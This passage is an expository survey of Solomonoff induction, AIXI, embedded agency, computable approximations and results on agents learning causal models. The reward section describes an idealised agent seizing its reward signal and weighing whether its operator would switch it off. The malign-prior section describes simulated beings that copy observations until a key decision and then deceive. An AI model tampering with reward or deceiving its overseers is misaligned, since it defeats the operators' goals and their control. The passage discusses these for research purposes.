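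The reading rule also means that the agent can't explain any observations it likes by positing a world that contains everything. A short program can list every finite string of bits, so its output includes the camera's record. But the record's position in the list carries as much information as the record itself, so the program doesn't explain the record. Doubling the size of a hypothesized world has a smaller effect, adding one bit to the coordinates of a location within it.

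### An agent that is part of its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. AIXI may consider an environment in which a technician opens the agent's casing, and that environment may correctly predict what the camera will show. But the environment can't represent the technician as changing how the agent chooses, because AIXI plans as though nothing in the environment could change its policy. A real agent's memory and calculations obey the same physics as everything else. Researchers call the problem of reasoning from inside the environment *embedded agency*.

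Solomonoff's predictor is also not part of the world it predicts. Wyeth points out that it does not favor hypotheses on which a predictor receives the observations. The data could just as well come from the inside of a star or from a cloud of dust, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. We would consider this nearly certain in advance, since anything that makes predictions about our universe is presumably in it.

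The most direct remedy is to apply the universal prior to the whole record, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*. It treats its own actions as evidence, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do. The convergence theorem doesn't cover joint AIXI, because none of the agent's hypotheses generates its actions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

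Their test is a very simple environment that returns each action as the next percept, so an action of 1 gives a percept of 1. They show that for some sequences of actions, the joint predictor's probability for the correct percept falls below a fixed level, itself less than 1, infinitely often. The probability it gives to the entire sequence of correct percepts therefore tends to zero, so the joint predictor lacks the dominance over environments that AIXI's usual mixture has.

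Normalising the joint predictor restores some of what it lost. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalised version's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable environment that keeps producing percepts, whatever the actions. Together, the two results show that the unnormalised predictor fails in the copying environment because it keeps assigning probability to the record ending, not because it predicts the wrong percept.

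The question is open for environments that involve chance. It is also unclear how much the negative result matters in practice, since no program can generate the actions that cause the problem and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture that updates its weights only on percepts, following Ortega's rule, but allows actions to count as evidence in each hypothesis's forecasts. This mixture dominates both the joint predictor and AIXI's usual one, so it can't fail on the copying environment in this way.

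In other designs, the agent's hypotheses include the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of *reflective AIXI*, whose environments can consult an oracle about machines like themselves, because a program can approximate such an oracle in the limit. Reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest, modeling the agent as only a collection of bits on the world's own tape. Their model covers every way the world could alter the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

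### Reward for a state or for a signal

Reward is one of the agent's percepts, so a hypothesis needs a reading rule for it too. Suppose an operator watches a cleaning robot and presses a button that the robot can see whenever the room is tidy. The button sends a reward of 1 down a wire. The reward is 1 when the room is tidy under the *state hypothesis*, and when a signal comes down the wire under the *signal hypothesis*. If the operator makes no mistakes, both hypotheses fit the record equally well.

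Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. They find that the agent can never distinguish the message from what it refers to. It may conclude that sending the reward satisfied the operator, and no observation can refute this. The agent then has a reason to take control of the signal (*wireheading*).

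The prior odds depend on the reading rules, because both hypotheses can share the same laws and starting conditions. The signal rule has to locate a wire, which takes few bits if the program has already located the camera and the wire and camera lead to the same computer. The state rule has to define tidiness, which could take many bits, though a program that models the operator may already contain a definition it can reuse. If the signal rule is ten bits longer, the odds against the signal hypothesis are about a thousand to one, and tidying the room correctly for years won't increase those odds. The signal hypothesis therefore keeps substantial weight if the agent's list includes it and its rule is not much longer than the state rule.

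The robot could test the two hypotheses as predictions of reward by pressing the button itself while the room is a mess. Suppose each hypothesis allows a 1 per cent chance of error. If the reward arrives, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the signal hypothesis, and three such trials shift them by a factor of nearly a million. A mistake by the operator would have the same effect as a trial. If the wire works, no experiment of this kind can favour the state hypothesis, because the robot's reward is whatever comes down the wire.

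Whether the robot would try this depends on the calculation in the two-button example. Suppose that tidying earns 0.6 per step, controlling the signal would earn 1, and a failed trial loses one step's reward. An agent that discounts rewards by 0.05 per cent per step should then run the trial even at odds of a thousand to one against the signal hypothesis. If it believes that the operator would switch it off for touching the button, the trial is worth far less, and like the agent with the dogmatic prior, it may never find out whether the hypothesis is true.

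One objection is that the designer could choose the prior. A prior that penalized signal rules by an extra 100 bits would make the trial pointless for any agent with ordinary patience. But only 16 mistakes by the operator would cancel that penalty, and the designer would need to specify in advance which rules count as signals.

Another objection is that the signal hypothesis, taken as a prediction, is true. The reward does come down the wire, so an agent that believes this is right about causes, and the trouble comes from its goal of maximising what it receives. An agent could instead be built to treat reward as evidence about what the operator wants. If the robot pressed the button itself, the press would give no evidence about what the operator wants, so the trial wouldn't count for or against the goal of a tidy room. A written explanation from the operator would be one more message that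 the agent has to interpret. The odds between the two goals would stay at their prior value, much as they do between a planner and goal and the pair with both reversed. Cohen and colleagues also discuss proposals that change the agent rather than its beliefs, such as imitating people, caring only about the near future and avoiding risk, and they have concerns about each.

### Programs that contain reasoning beings

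Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign". He meant that much of its weight may be on hypotheses whose predictions depend on somebody's intentions. Xu explains the argument in more detail in his essay.

Xu imagines a programming language in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs that text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to use that command to run ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that produces a camera's record might simulate another world, whose inhabitants simulate ours and reproduce what the camera sees.

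The argument assumes that some very short programs generate worlds with regular laws, in which intelligent beings evolve and gain control of their surroundings. It also assumes that some of those beings discover that their world has a short description, which means that events in it affect what the universal prior predicts, and that they want to influence other worlds. Finally, they must be able to work out where somebody is using the prior to make an important decision, and to write that person's observations in a place in their own world where a short rule can read them out. They would copy the observations faithfully until the decision, then write something false that served their purposes.

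Xu argues that such a hypothesis needs no extra length to specify when the deception starts. Its program contains only physics and a reading rule, and the beings decide when to deceive.

Xu estimates the length of such a program by starting with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. In a suitable language, the rules take about 6 bytes. Xu guesses that a starting pattern capable of producing intelligent life would fit into 8 more, and a reading rule into 2. The total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, but Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

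### What the beings would have to compute

The universal prior does not penalize programs for long running times, but the beings have to run their simulations with resources they could use for something else. Xu replies that the amount of resources needed is roughly fixed and the number of worlds they could influence is large.

The blogger nostalgebraist objects in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) that beings inside a computable world can't compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At most they can simulate people who use some computable substitute for it. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that must run an entire universe before it predicts a single bit is extremely slow. The beings would therefore have little influence over the priors people do use, even though they could influence the universal prior.

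Self-reference creates a further problem. The substitute has to run the beings' own world as one of its hypotheses, so their simulation of the substitute's user eventually contains a simulation of themselves. This inner copy runs much more slowly than they do. By the time it reaches the moment when the reading rule takes their output, nostalgebraist argues, that moment is far in the beings' past and they can no longer change what they wrote.

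A commenter replied that steering a process rarely requires simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signs of competence the officials will trust, without simulating the government. In this view the beings need only a good approximation, and assuming that they find one is a normal idealisation. The blogger answered with an example from fluid mechanics. Setting a fluid's viscosity to exactly zero removes the thin layer of slow air around a wing, which makes the theory badly wrong about the wing however small the real viscosity is. Giving the beings exact access to the prior might be a similarly bad idealisation. The objection rules out exact control, but nobody has shown how much an approximation would achieve.

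The beings also can't see what the program prints, because printing leaves no trace in their world. Xu suggests that they could send the same message through many plausible channels at once. Among the programs that contain them, the ones for which they guess correctly only need to outweigh the plain physical hypothesis.

### What it costs to find this camera

That comparison turns on the reading rules. Let R be the length of the rule in the plain hypothesis. Let B be the length of the beings' world together with the rule that reads their message. Both hypotheses also have to specify the agent's world, because the beings must pick it out from all the worlds they could imitate, and this cost cancels if they divide their efforts among worlds in the same proportions as the prior. Finally, let T be the number of bits needed to pick this agent's camera from everything the beings choose to imitate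 in that world. Their hypothesis outweighs the plain one if

B + T < R

T may be small, because the beings can ignore stars, dust clouds and trivial decisions. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a machine on which the beings' own world looks simple, and that one in a thousand decisions is important. By concentrating on these cases, the beings would raise their weight in them by a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or 30 to 40 bits.

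Suppose that R is 500 bits and T is 30. With Xu's figure of 128 bits for B, the beings' hypothesis is 342 bits shorter than the plain one and gets practically all the weight. If B is 1,000 bits, which is well within Xu's range, the beings' hypothesis is 530 bits longer and gets almost none. Xu compares that range, 10 to 1,000 bytes, with a megabyte, an estimate of the raw information the agent will have observed by the time it makes an important decision. This comparison makes B seem less significant than it is, because the plain hypothesis may be far shorter than its data. A few thousand bits of physics and a reading rule could generate a megabyte of observations.

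Wyeth at first rejected the malign argument because the beings also have to find the agent's planet. He now accepts that they get most of that information without extra bits, since they care only about decision makers. But he thinks their advantage can't be large. If a short program produces a world full of intelligence, the plain hypothesis can use that program to define intelligence and search for it in the agent's world. R is then at most B + T plus the length of the search program. This does limit the beings' advantage, but a 50-bit search program would still allow odds of 10^15 to 1 in their favour.

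Dai argues that the number of simulations matters as well. If the beings ran a trillion copies of the agent's world, each copy would weigh about as much as the original, so together they would far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Whether they do depends on how the reading rule locates them. If it uses coordinates, each copy adds another rule of the same length, and the weights add up. If it locates the simulations as a class and then picks one by number, the number takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. Extra copies therefore raise the combined weight only until it matches the weight of a rule that locates simulations in general.

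### How far the weights can be known

Data would eventually count against hypotheses in which the beings intervene. A complete hypothesis must specify when they intervene, and Wyeth observes that only moments with short descriptions can have much weight. There are few such moments, as with late-change hypotheses, and each one that passes without an intervention removes some of the weight. He adds that description length grows so slowly with time that the agent might have reason to worry for many years, especially around important decisions.

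The convergence theorem gives limited protection against this. It bounds the number of errors, regardless of how much depends on each one, and for a deterministic world that takes a megabyte to describe, it allows up to eight million wrong guesses. One commenter on Wyeth's essay pointed out that a hypothesis with a purpose could stay well within such a bound by making false predictions only on the few occasions when they matter.

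Beings in many different worlds might also try to push a decision in different directions. Their efforts could then cancel out, and knowing this, they might not try. Xu replies that one simple world may have most of the influence over any given decision. If a hundred worlds had equal influence, their beings could also draw lots to decide who acts, giving each world a 1 per cent chance.

Wyeth adds that the argument requires intelligent life to evolve fairly early in the beings' world, because a very late time may take too many bits to specify. That life must also care a great deal about worlds it will never see, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. The agent's own world must be computable and preferably simple, yet the agent must be able to reason about its manipulators. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the universal prior probably isn't malign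 "in practice". Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general one can replace it. If so, changing the prior would not be enough to remove the problem.

No procedure can settle the matter by calculating B, T and R, and their values also depend on the universal machine. For example, B is shorter on a machine that has the Game of Life as a basic command, and R is shorter on one with a built-in command for finding cameras. Translating between two reasonable languages could easily take a few hundred bits, as much as the differences the argument depends on.

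## What computable approximations keep and lose

A real agent runs some program, and no program can calculate M. The claim that a "sufficiently smart" agent would find the true causal model therefore can't be about Solomonoff's agent itself. Agents with more computing power may come closer to that ideal, and some of its guarantees do carry over to programs. But the guarantee that made M attractive, convergence in every computable world, does not carry over, however much computing power the agent has.

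### Putnam's argument

Hilary Putnam published his argument in 1963 as a criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was looking for a single formal method of inductive inference. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

The proof uses the same construction as the proof that no computable hypothesis dominates all the others. For any computable predictor p, a program can run p at each step and output a bit that p gave a probability of at most 0.6. Anyone with that program could predict every bit with certainty, but p's predictions never converge on the right answers, and its log loss is at least 0.73 bits at every step.

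A sequence that defeats a predictor can have an obvious pattern. If we always write down the bit that Laplace's rule considers less probable, and a 0 when there is a tie, we get 010101…. Laplace's rule forever gives each 0 a probability of exactly one half and each 1 less than that, because its predictions depend on the number of ones so far, not their order. Adding "repeat 01" to the predictor's list of hypotheses fixes this failure, but a different sequence defeats the new predictor. Some sequence also defeats an agent that keeps extending its list, because its rule for extending the list is part of its program.

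No computable agent can learn every computable hypothesis, although for each one there is a computable agent that can learn it. If an agent averages over a list of computable hypotheses, the regret bound still holds against each of them, and its predictions converge if the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent is therefore "sufficiently smart" only relative to a world, and anyone who calls it smart enough for our world is assuming more about our world than that it is computable.

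### Estimates without a margin of error

An agent might still try to use M itself by running a program that approximates it with rising lower bounds on M(x). These don't give rising lower bounds on M's predictions, because a prediction is a ratio, and raising the bound on the denominator lowers the estimate. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) that no other method gives rising lower bounds on the predictions either.

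Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. It uses the fact that on any computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1. If such a program existed, we could use it to generate a sequence by writing 1s until its lower bound on the probability of another 1 passes one half, then writing a 0, and repeating. The bound would pass one half each time, because continuing with 1s forever would give a computable sequence, on which M's probability for another 1 tends to 1. The generated sequence would therefore be computable and contain infinitely many 0s, each with a probability below one half under M. This contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences, so the program can't exist.

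M's predictions are still limit-computable, so a program can produce estimates that converge to the right values. Leike compares this to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop whenever we like for a provisional answer. The answer will be close if the program has run long enough, but we don't know whether it has. A program also can't supply a margin of error that reliably shrinks to zero, because that would make M's predictions computable. We could then use Putnam's argument to construct a computable sequence on which they fail.

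Sterkenburg considers a forecaster with a deadline, who must decide when to stop the approximation. If the forecaster uses a computable stopping rule, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is a computable pattern that it will never learn. If the rule isn't computable, a computer can't carry out the procedure. Widening the class of permitted methods doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the class of all limit-computable predictors and at every higher level of incomputability.

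An apparent improvement to M can make it harder to compute. One could try to remove M's missing probability by counting only the programs that print forever, but Leike shows that on some universal machines the result isn't even limit-computable. It is harder to determine whether a program will keep printing forever than whether it will ever stop. AIXI's choices aren't limit-computable in general either, because two actions may have exactly the same value and no series of estimates reliably detects a tie. An agent that only has to come within a fixed margin of the best value avoids this problem.

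### Neth's dilemma

Critics of the universal prior often object that its predictions depend on the choice of machine and that nobody can compute them. The standard reply to the first objection is that universal priors for different machines dominate one another, so by the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins their normalised versions merge, with probability 1 under any of them. The standard reply to the second is that we can compute approximations, for instance by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time. Neth argues that a defender can't give both replies, because the approximations need not merge.

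Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can give probability zero to different sequences, and then the choice of machine and the choice of approximation method may not lose their influence over time. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved that if one prior gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first must give positive probability to the two *polarising*, meaning that the same evidence drives them towards maximal disagreement.

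Suppose one agent uses Laplace's rule, and another splits its prior weight evenly between Laplace's rule and "repeat 01". Both watch 010101…. After 20 bits, the second agent's odds in favour of "repeat 01" are about 3.9 million to one, while the first agent still thinks the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second agent's probability that the pattern will continue forever starts at one half and tends to 1, while the first agent's stays at zero. Neither agent is a serious approximation to M, but serious computable approximations also miss some patterns.

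A defender of the universal prior could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. These would merge, but Neth objects that they would all rule out some computable sequences in advance, which is the sort of substantive assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. A defender could instead say that M gives an agent's real probabilities and the approximations are only tools for reporting them, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it can neither represent nor act on.

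The dilemma is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the world. If two approximations both dominate the true hypothesis, both merge with the truth and so with each other. Lasting disagreement arises only in worlds where at least one of them fails to merge with the truth. Such disagreement may be tolerable to someone willing to assume more about the world than that it is computable. Neth makes a similar point about subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of assumptions.

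### M as an ideal

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction, even though no one can compute it. On this view, progress in machine learning means getting closer to the standard as computers improve.

Sterkenburg objects that every computable method already counts as an approximation to M for some universal machine. An example is a predictor that always predicts the opposite of whatever has occurred most often. One can define a universal machine on which the only programs that do anything within certain limits of length and time run this predictor. The approximation to M under those limits is then the same predictor. Any history of the field could therefore be described as movement towards M. Sterkenburg thinks the advice to approximate M amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, and every approximation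 lacks convergence in all computable worlds, the one property that set M apart.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, make the best recent case for the ideal. They begin with why a learner needs some bias. Suppose a function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range, and we know that it maps 4, 8 and 11 to themselves. About 288 quintillion functions fit, divided equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, so a learner that starts by treating all functions alike learns nothing about 0 from the three known values.

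Whatever makes learning possible must be present before the data. Experience with earlier functions doesn't provide it, because a series of learning problems is itself one large learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Evolution doesn't provide it either. In a toy population where every possible function is equally common among the creatures, those that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth.

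Ebtekar and colleagues propose a bias towards what is accessible from the learner's "information vantage point", meaning all the information it already has. Someone who knows *Hamlet* by heart can specify its text with only the title, while another person may need to supply the whole play. The proposal runs Solomonoff induction on a universal machine that can consult all of the learner's information. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can outperform this method only to the extent that the predictor's own code contains information about the data.

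This approach improves on the search for a natural machine. If the ideal agent has the physics textbook that could have given a rival an enormous advantage, it can now use the book too. The approach also gives a reason to care about short programs that doesn't depend on the world being simple. Agents with different information then have different ideals, which seems acceptable. But the theorem is about the exact, incomputable predictor. For any approximation, there is still a computable sequence on which it never does well, and the theorem doesn't help us choose an approximation. Sterkenburg's objection to the ideal as practical advice therefore still applies.

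### What a small error can cost

Even a very good approximation can do badly in a particular world. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose average log loss exceeds that of the universal mixture by at most η bits, when the mixture itself generates the data. Its total squared error in a world μ can be of the order of

K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ))

Exact Solomonoff induction has only the first term. Li and Teng prove that the second is unavoidable for infinitely many computable worlds.

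The proof worsens a good predictor's forecasts only after a beginning that the mixture considers improbable, so the average loss barely rises. Suppose the true sequence begins with a stretch to which the mixture assigns probability 2^(-20), and the predictor's next 10,485 forecasts along that sequence are replaced with 50/50 forecasts. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but under the mixture the replaced forecasts are used with probability less than one in a million, so the expected extra loss is below 0.01 bits in total. In a deterministic world that produces the true sequence, however, every replaced forecast adds one half to the squared error, for a total of more than 5,200.

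If worlds are drawn at random with the prior weights, the average excess error is only of order η. Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why trained models do well on benchmarks overall but poorly in rare settings. If the mix of worlds changes after training, but no world becomes more than C times as common, the error is at most of order log C + Cη.

The average is of little use to an agent that wants the truth about one complicated world. If that world takes 100 bits to describe, η can be multiplied by as much as 2^100. Also, no computable predictor can stay within a fixed, finite η of the universal mixture forever. If one did, Li and Teng's bound would make its total error finite in every computable world, which Putnam's argument shows is impossible.

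### Charging for running time

One can change the prior so that slow programs get less weight, instead of cutting M off at an arbitrary limit. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced such a *speed prior* in 2002. For example, a program's weight might halve each time its running time doubles.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that their version of the speed prior can learn to predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. Computing this prior takes doubly exponential time, which grows like 2^(2^n), a function that exceeds 10^300 when n is only 10. If the sequence is itself computable in polynomial time, computing the prior takes only exponential time. They also prove that Schmidhuber's original speed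 prior predicts such deterministic sequences well, but leave open how it performs on random sources.

They also show that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Putnam's diagonal argument explains why. If a prior were fast, one could quickly compute a sequence that contradicts each of its predictions, and the prior would fail to learn that fast pattern. A predictor must therefore be slower than the patterns it is guaranteed to learn. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) also limits the length of programs, which makes the calculation finite but doesn't guarantee convergence even to the speed prior.

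A preference for speed also affects which explanation an agent adopts. Suppose a shortcut predicts the same observations as a simulation of the true mechanism but runs a billion times faster. If each doubling of running time adds a one-bit penalty, the simulation's penalty is about 30 bits larger than the shortcut's, and no observation will reduce that difference. An agent that adopts the shortcut predicts observations equally well but may be wrong about the effects of interventions.

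### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016) gives another constructive answer, though it began with a different problem, how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted. It treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market. Every day the agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for each of a growing list of sentences, and a share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program can calculate each day's prices.

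The prices settle in the long run, because if one kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6. To compare the final prices with M, we can use a series of new symbols that don't occur in the axioms and let the nth symbol stand for the nth bit of a sequence. The final prices then dominate M, and their probabilities sum to 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes the inductor as a computable approximation to this dominating distribution.

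M doesn't dominate the final prices in return. A *completion* of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, labels every arithmetical sentence true or false without contradicting the axioms. No program can compute one. The final prices give positive probability to the set of all completions, while M gives it zero. If someone reasoned about arithmetic by conditioning M on one axiom after another, the joint probability of those axioms under M would shrink to zero, and the results could be badly wrong.

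However, this dominance holds only for the final prices, reached in the limit. Those prices are limit-computable, but an agent that reads the prices on a computable schedule is a computable predictor, so a diagonal sequence can be constructed against it too. Compared with a program that approximates M for a limited time, a logical inductor offers some protection before the limit, because any lasting mispricing that an efficient trader could exploit must eventually disappear. This protection does not require knowing how far the current prices are from the final ones.

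### Neural networks as approximations

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to approximate Solomonoff induction. As Li and Teng describe the method, a universal machine runs random programs of limited length and running time, and a network learns to predict the output symbol by symbol. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, so it can adapt to a new sequence only through the part it has already seen.

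Suppose we repeatedly pick a hypothesis ν with probability w(ν) and let it generate a sequence. The predictor with the lowest average log loss over these sequences is the mixture ξ with the same weights, and any other predictor's excess loss is its relative entropy from ξ. A network trained to the minimum loss would therefore predict as ξ does, and ξ approaches a universal prior as we relax the limits on the programs. Real training stops short of the minimum, so the results on small errors apply there.

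*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) replies that the random programs, not the training objective, supply the bias towards short programs. The objection is right about the experiment's limits. The same network trained on weather records would move towards a mixture that fits weather records. An experiment of this design can show that a network can imitate a bounded version of M when given suitably prepared data, but not that ordinary training leads to this result.

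In work published in 2025, Mingard and colleagues looked for a bias in untrained neural networks. They studied fully connected networks with a standard activation function (ReLU), whose task was to learn Boolean functions. A Boolean function gives a yes or no for every combination of yes-or-no inputs. With seven inputs, it is a table of 128 bits, and there are 2^128 such tables. They set the network's parameters at random many times and recorded which function resulted. If every table were equally likely, simple functions would almost never appear.

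According to Sterkenburg's account, Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity between neural networks and Solomonoff induction, since the networks could represent every function but strongly favoured simple ones. The probability of a function f roughly followed 2^(-K̃(f)), where K̃, their stand-in for K, is a complexity measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. The result hardly depended on how the networks' parameters were sampled, and other complexity measures gave similar results.

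Sterkenburg accepts that the bias is interesting and possibly important, but denies that this prior can sensibly be called a proxy for *the* universal simplicity prior. Any prior favours objects that are short in some code, and this one happens to match the code of a popular compressor. For example, a function whose table is filled with binary digits of π has a short program once the table is long enough, but Lempel–Ziv compression barely shortens the table, so M would favour it and a prior based on K̃ would not. Sterkenburg concludes that one should ask which kinds of data the networks' bias suits. M's convergence theorem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't apply to any computable learner.

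### A bound from singular learning theory

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) connects M with a different measure of simplicity. Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* covers statistical models in which many parameter settings may give the same predictions. Its central quantity is the *learning coefficient*, λ. If we pick a setting at random from the prior, its loss is within a small amount t of the best possible with probability roughly proportional to t^λ. A low λ means that good settings take up a relatively large part of the parameter space. In a regular model, λ is half the number of parameters.

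Troiani and Murfet build a machine that turns coin flips into data from such a model. The machine starts with the whole parameter space and repeatedly picks a smaller cell inside the current one, according to the prior. Between these choices, it outputs data using the parameter setting at the centre of the current cell. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the exact average over all parameter settings.

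Since M dominates this machine, Watanabe's formula for the average gives a bound on M's log loss. For n independent observations,

−log M(data) ≤ n · L + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where L is the average loss of the best parameter setting on the data and m is a whole number that also depends on the model. For a regular model with 100 parameters, λ is 50, and after a million observations λ log n is about 1,000 bits. If a singular model has a λ of 10, this term is only about 200 bits, however many parameters the model has.

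The result combines two notions of simplicity in one formula. The model's description length is part of the bounded term, and the learning coefficient sets how fast the bound grows with the data. The result assumes that observations are independent and that a program can compute the model's probabilities. The bound holds because M does nearly as well as any computable method, including this kind of Bayesian learning. It is only an upper limit on M's loss, and M may do much better by using a program unrelated to the model. The result doesn't show that a trained network comes close to M, or that a low learning coefficient implies a short program.

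## Whether capable agents must have learned a causal model

We can also argue for the convergence claim without a universal prior, by inferring what a capable agent must know from what it can do. Suppose a hospital moves a doctor to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so symptoms no longer indicate what they did on the old ward. If the doctor can still tell which patients are most at risk, without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

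Richens and Everitt (2024) give this example in *Robust agents learn causal world models* and prove a general result behind it. A *distribution shift* is a change in the process that generates an agent's data, and they consider only shifts that someone could cause by intervening. An agent's regret under a shift is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. Their result is that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. If its regret is always zero, its choices are enough to identify the exact causal graph and probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its utility. When regret is small, the worst-case errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to it.

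The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many variables with finitely many values, and they include every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
- The agent's decision doesn't change any environment variable that affects its utility. A weather forecaster meets this condition, but a driver doesn't.
- No single policy is best however the environment behaves.
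- The agent has low regret under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it, shifting it or reversing it.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and whoever extracts the causal model knows the agent's utility function.

Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, so an agent that copes with unannounced shifts must know at least as much.

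The theorem also excludes a measure-zero set of environments. In one of them, a variable affects the spread of the agent's utility but never its average, so it has no effect on which decision is best. Like violations of faithfulness, such exact coincidences have probability zero under a smooth prior but not under the universal prior.

### Reading probabilities from a bet

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Let X be whether someone waters a plant and Y whether it flowers. The agent bets on Y and wins 1 if it is right. With probability q, a gardener cuts off the buds, which forces Y to 0. Otherwise the gardener waters the plant, which is do(X=1), and it flowers with an unknown probability p. The agent knows q but must bet before learning what the gardener did.

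The plant flowers with probability (1 − q)p, so an optimal agent bets on flowers while this is above one half. It switches at

q = 1 − 1/(2p)

If we raise q from zero and the agent switches at 0.375, then p is 1/(2 × 0.625), or 0.8, so we have learned what watering does from the agent's bets alone.

Now suppose the gardener leaves the plant dry, and the agent bets against flowers even when q is zero. Then p is below one half, so we need the opposite mixture, in which the gardener makes the plant flower with probability q. The agent should switch to betting on flowers when q + (1 − q)p reaches one half. If it switches at q = 2/7, then p = 0.3. Watering therefore raises the probability of flowers from 0.3 to 0.8.

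We can then work back to more distant causes. Suppose a reminder on the owner's phone affects the plant only through the watering, and the owner waters with probability r when the reminder is on. The plant then flowers with probability 0.8r + 0.3(1 − r). If someone turns the reminder on and the agent switches at q = 1/6, this probability is 0.6, so r = 0.6. Richens and Everitt's proof continues in this way through all the causes of the agent's utility.

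We can estimate p less precisely from the choices of an imperfect agent. If its regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch at any q where the two bets differ in value by at most 0.05. A switch at 0.375 then shows only that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. If dry plants flowered with probability 0.78, we might not be able to tell whether watering had any effect. The approximate model can therefore leave out weak causal relations.

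### What the agent has learned

Richens and Everitt call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, because anyone who knows the policy under every shift can calculate the model. The result is about behaviour and doesn't require a graph inside the agent. It would also hold for an agent that used an enormous table listing the right bet for every mixture of interventions.

A causal model would produce the same behaviour much more compactly. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, which is that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies. The same model works for any other utility function over the same variables, whereas the table covers only one. A capable agent of limited size would therefore plausibly use something like a causal model, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

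The result is still more informative than the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which people often cite to support the claim that any good controller must contain a model of what it controls. As Richens and Everitt point out, that theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and the function could be trivial.

### Agents that affect their environment

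Most useful actions, unlike a bet on whether a plant will flower, change something the agent cares about. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the theorem to such actions. Their example is a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. They give an algorithm that recovers causal knowledge from an optimal agent's choices and can also use existing causal knowledge. Under some conditions, a single robust agent's choices are enough to recover the full causal model and find optimal policies for other agents in the same environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan also apply their results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

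In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replace robustness to shifts with the ability to pursue many goals. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and chooses actions one after another. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be either to repair a machine step by step or to find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

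The *world model* in the theorem consists of the probabilities P that an action in one state leads to another state. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy determines estimates of these probabilities with an error of at most

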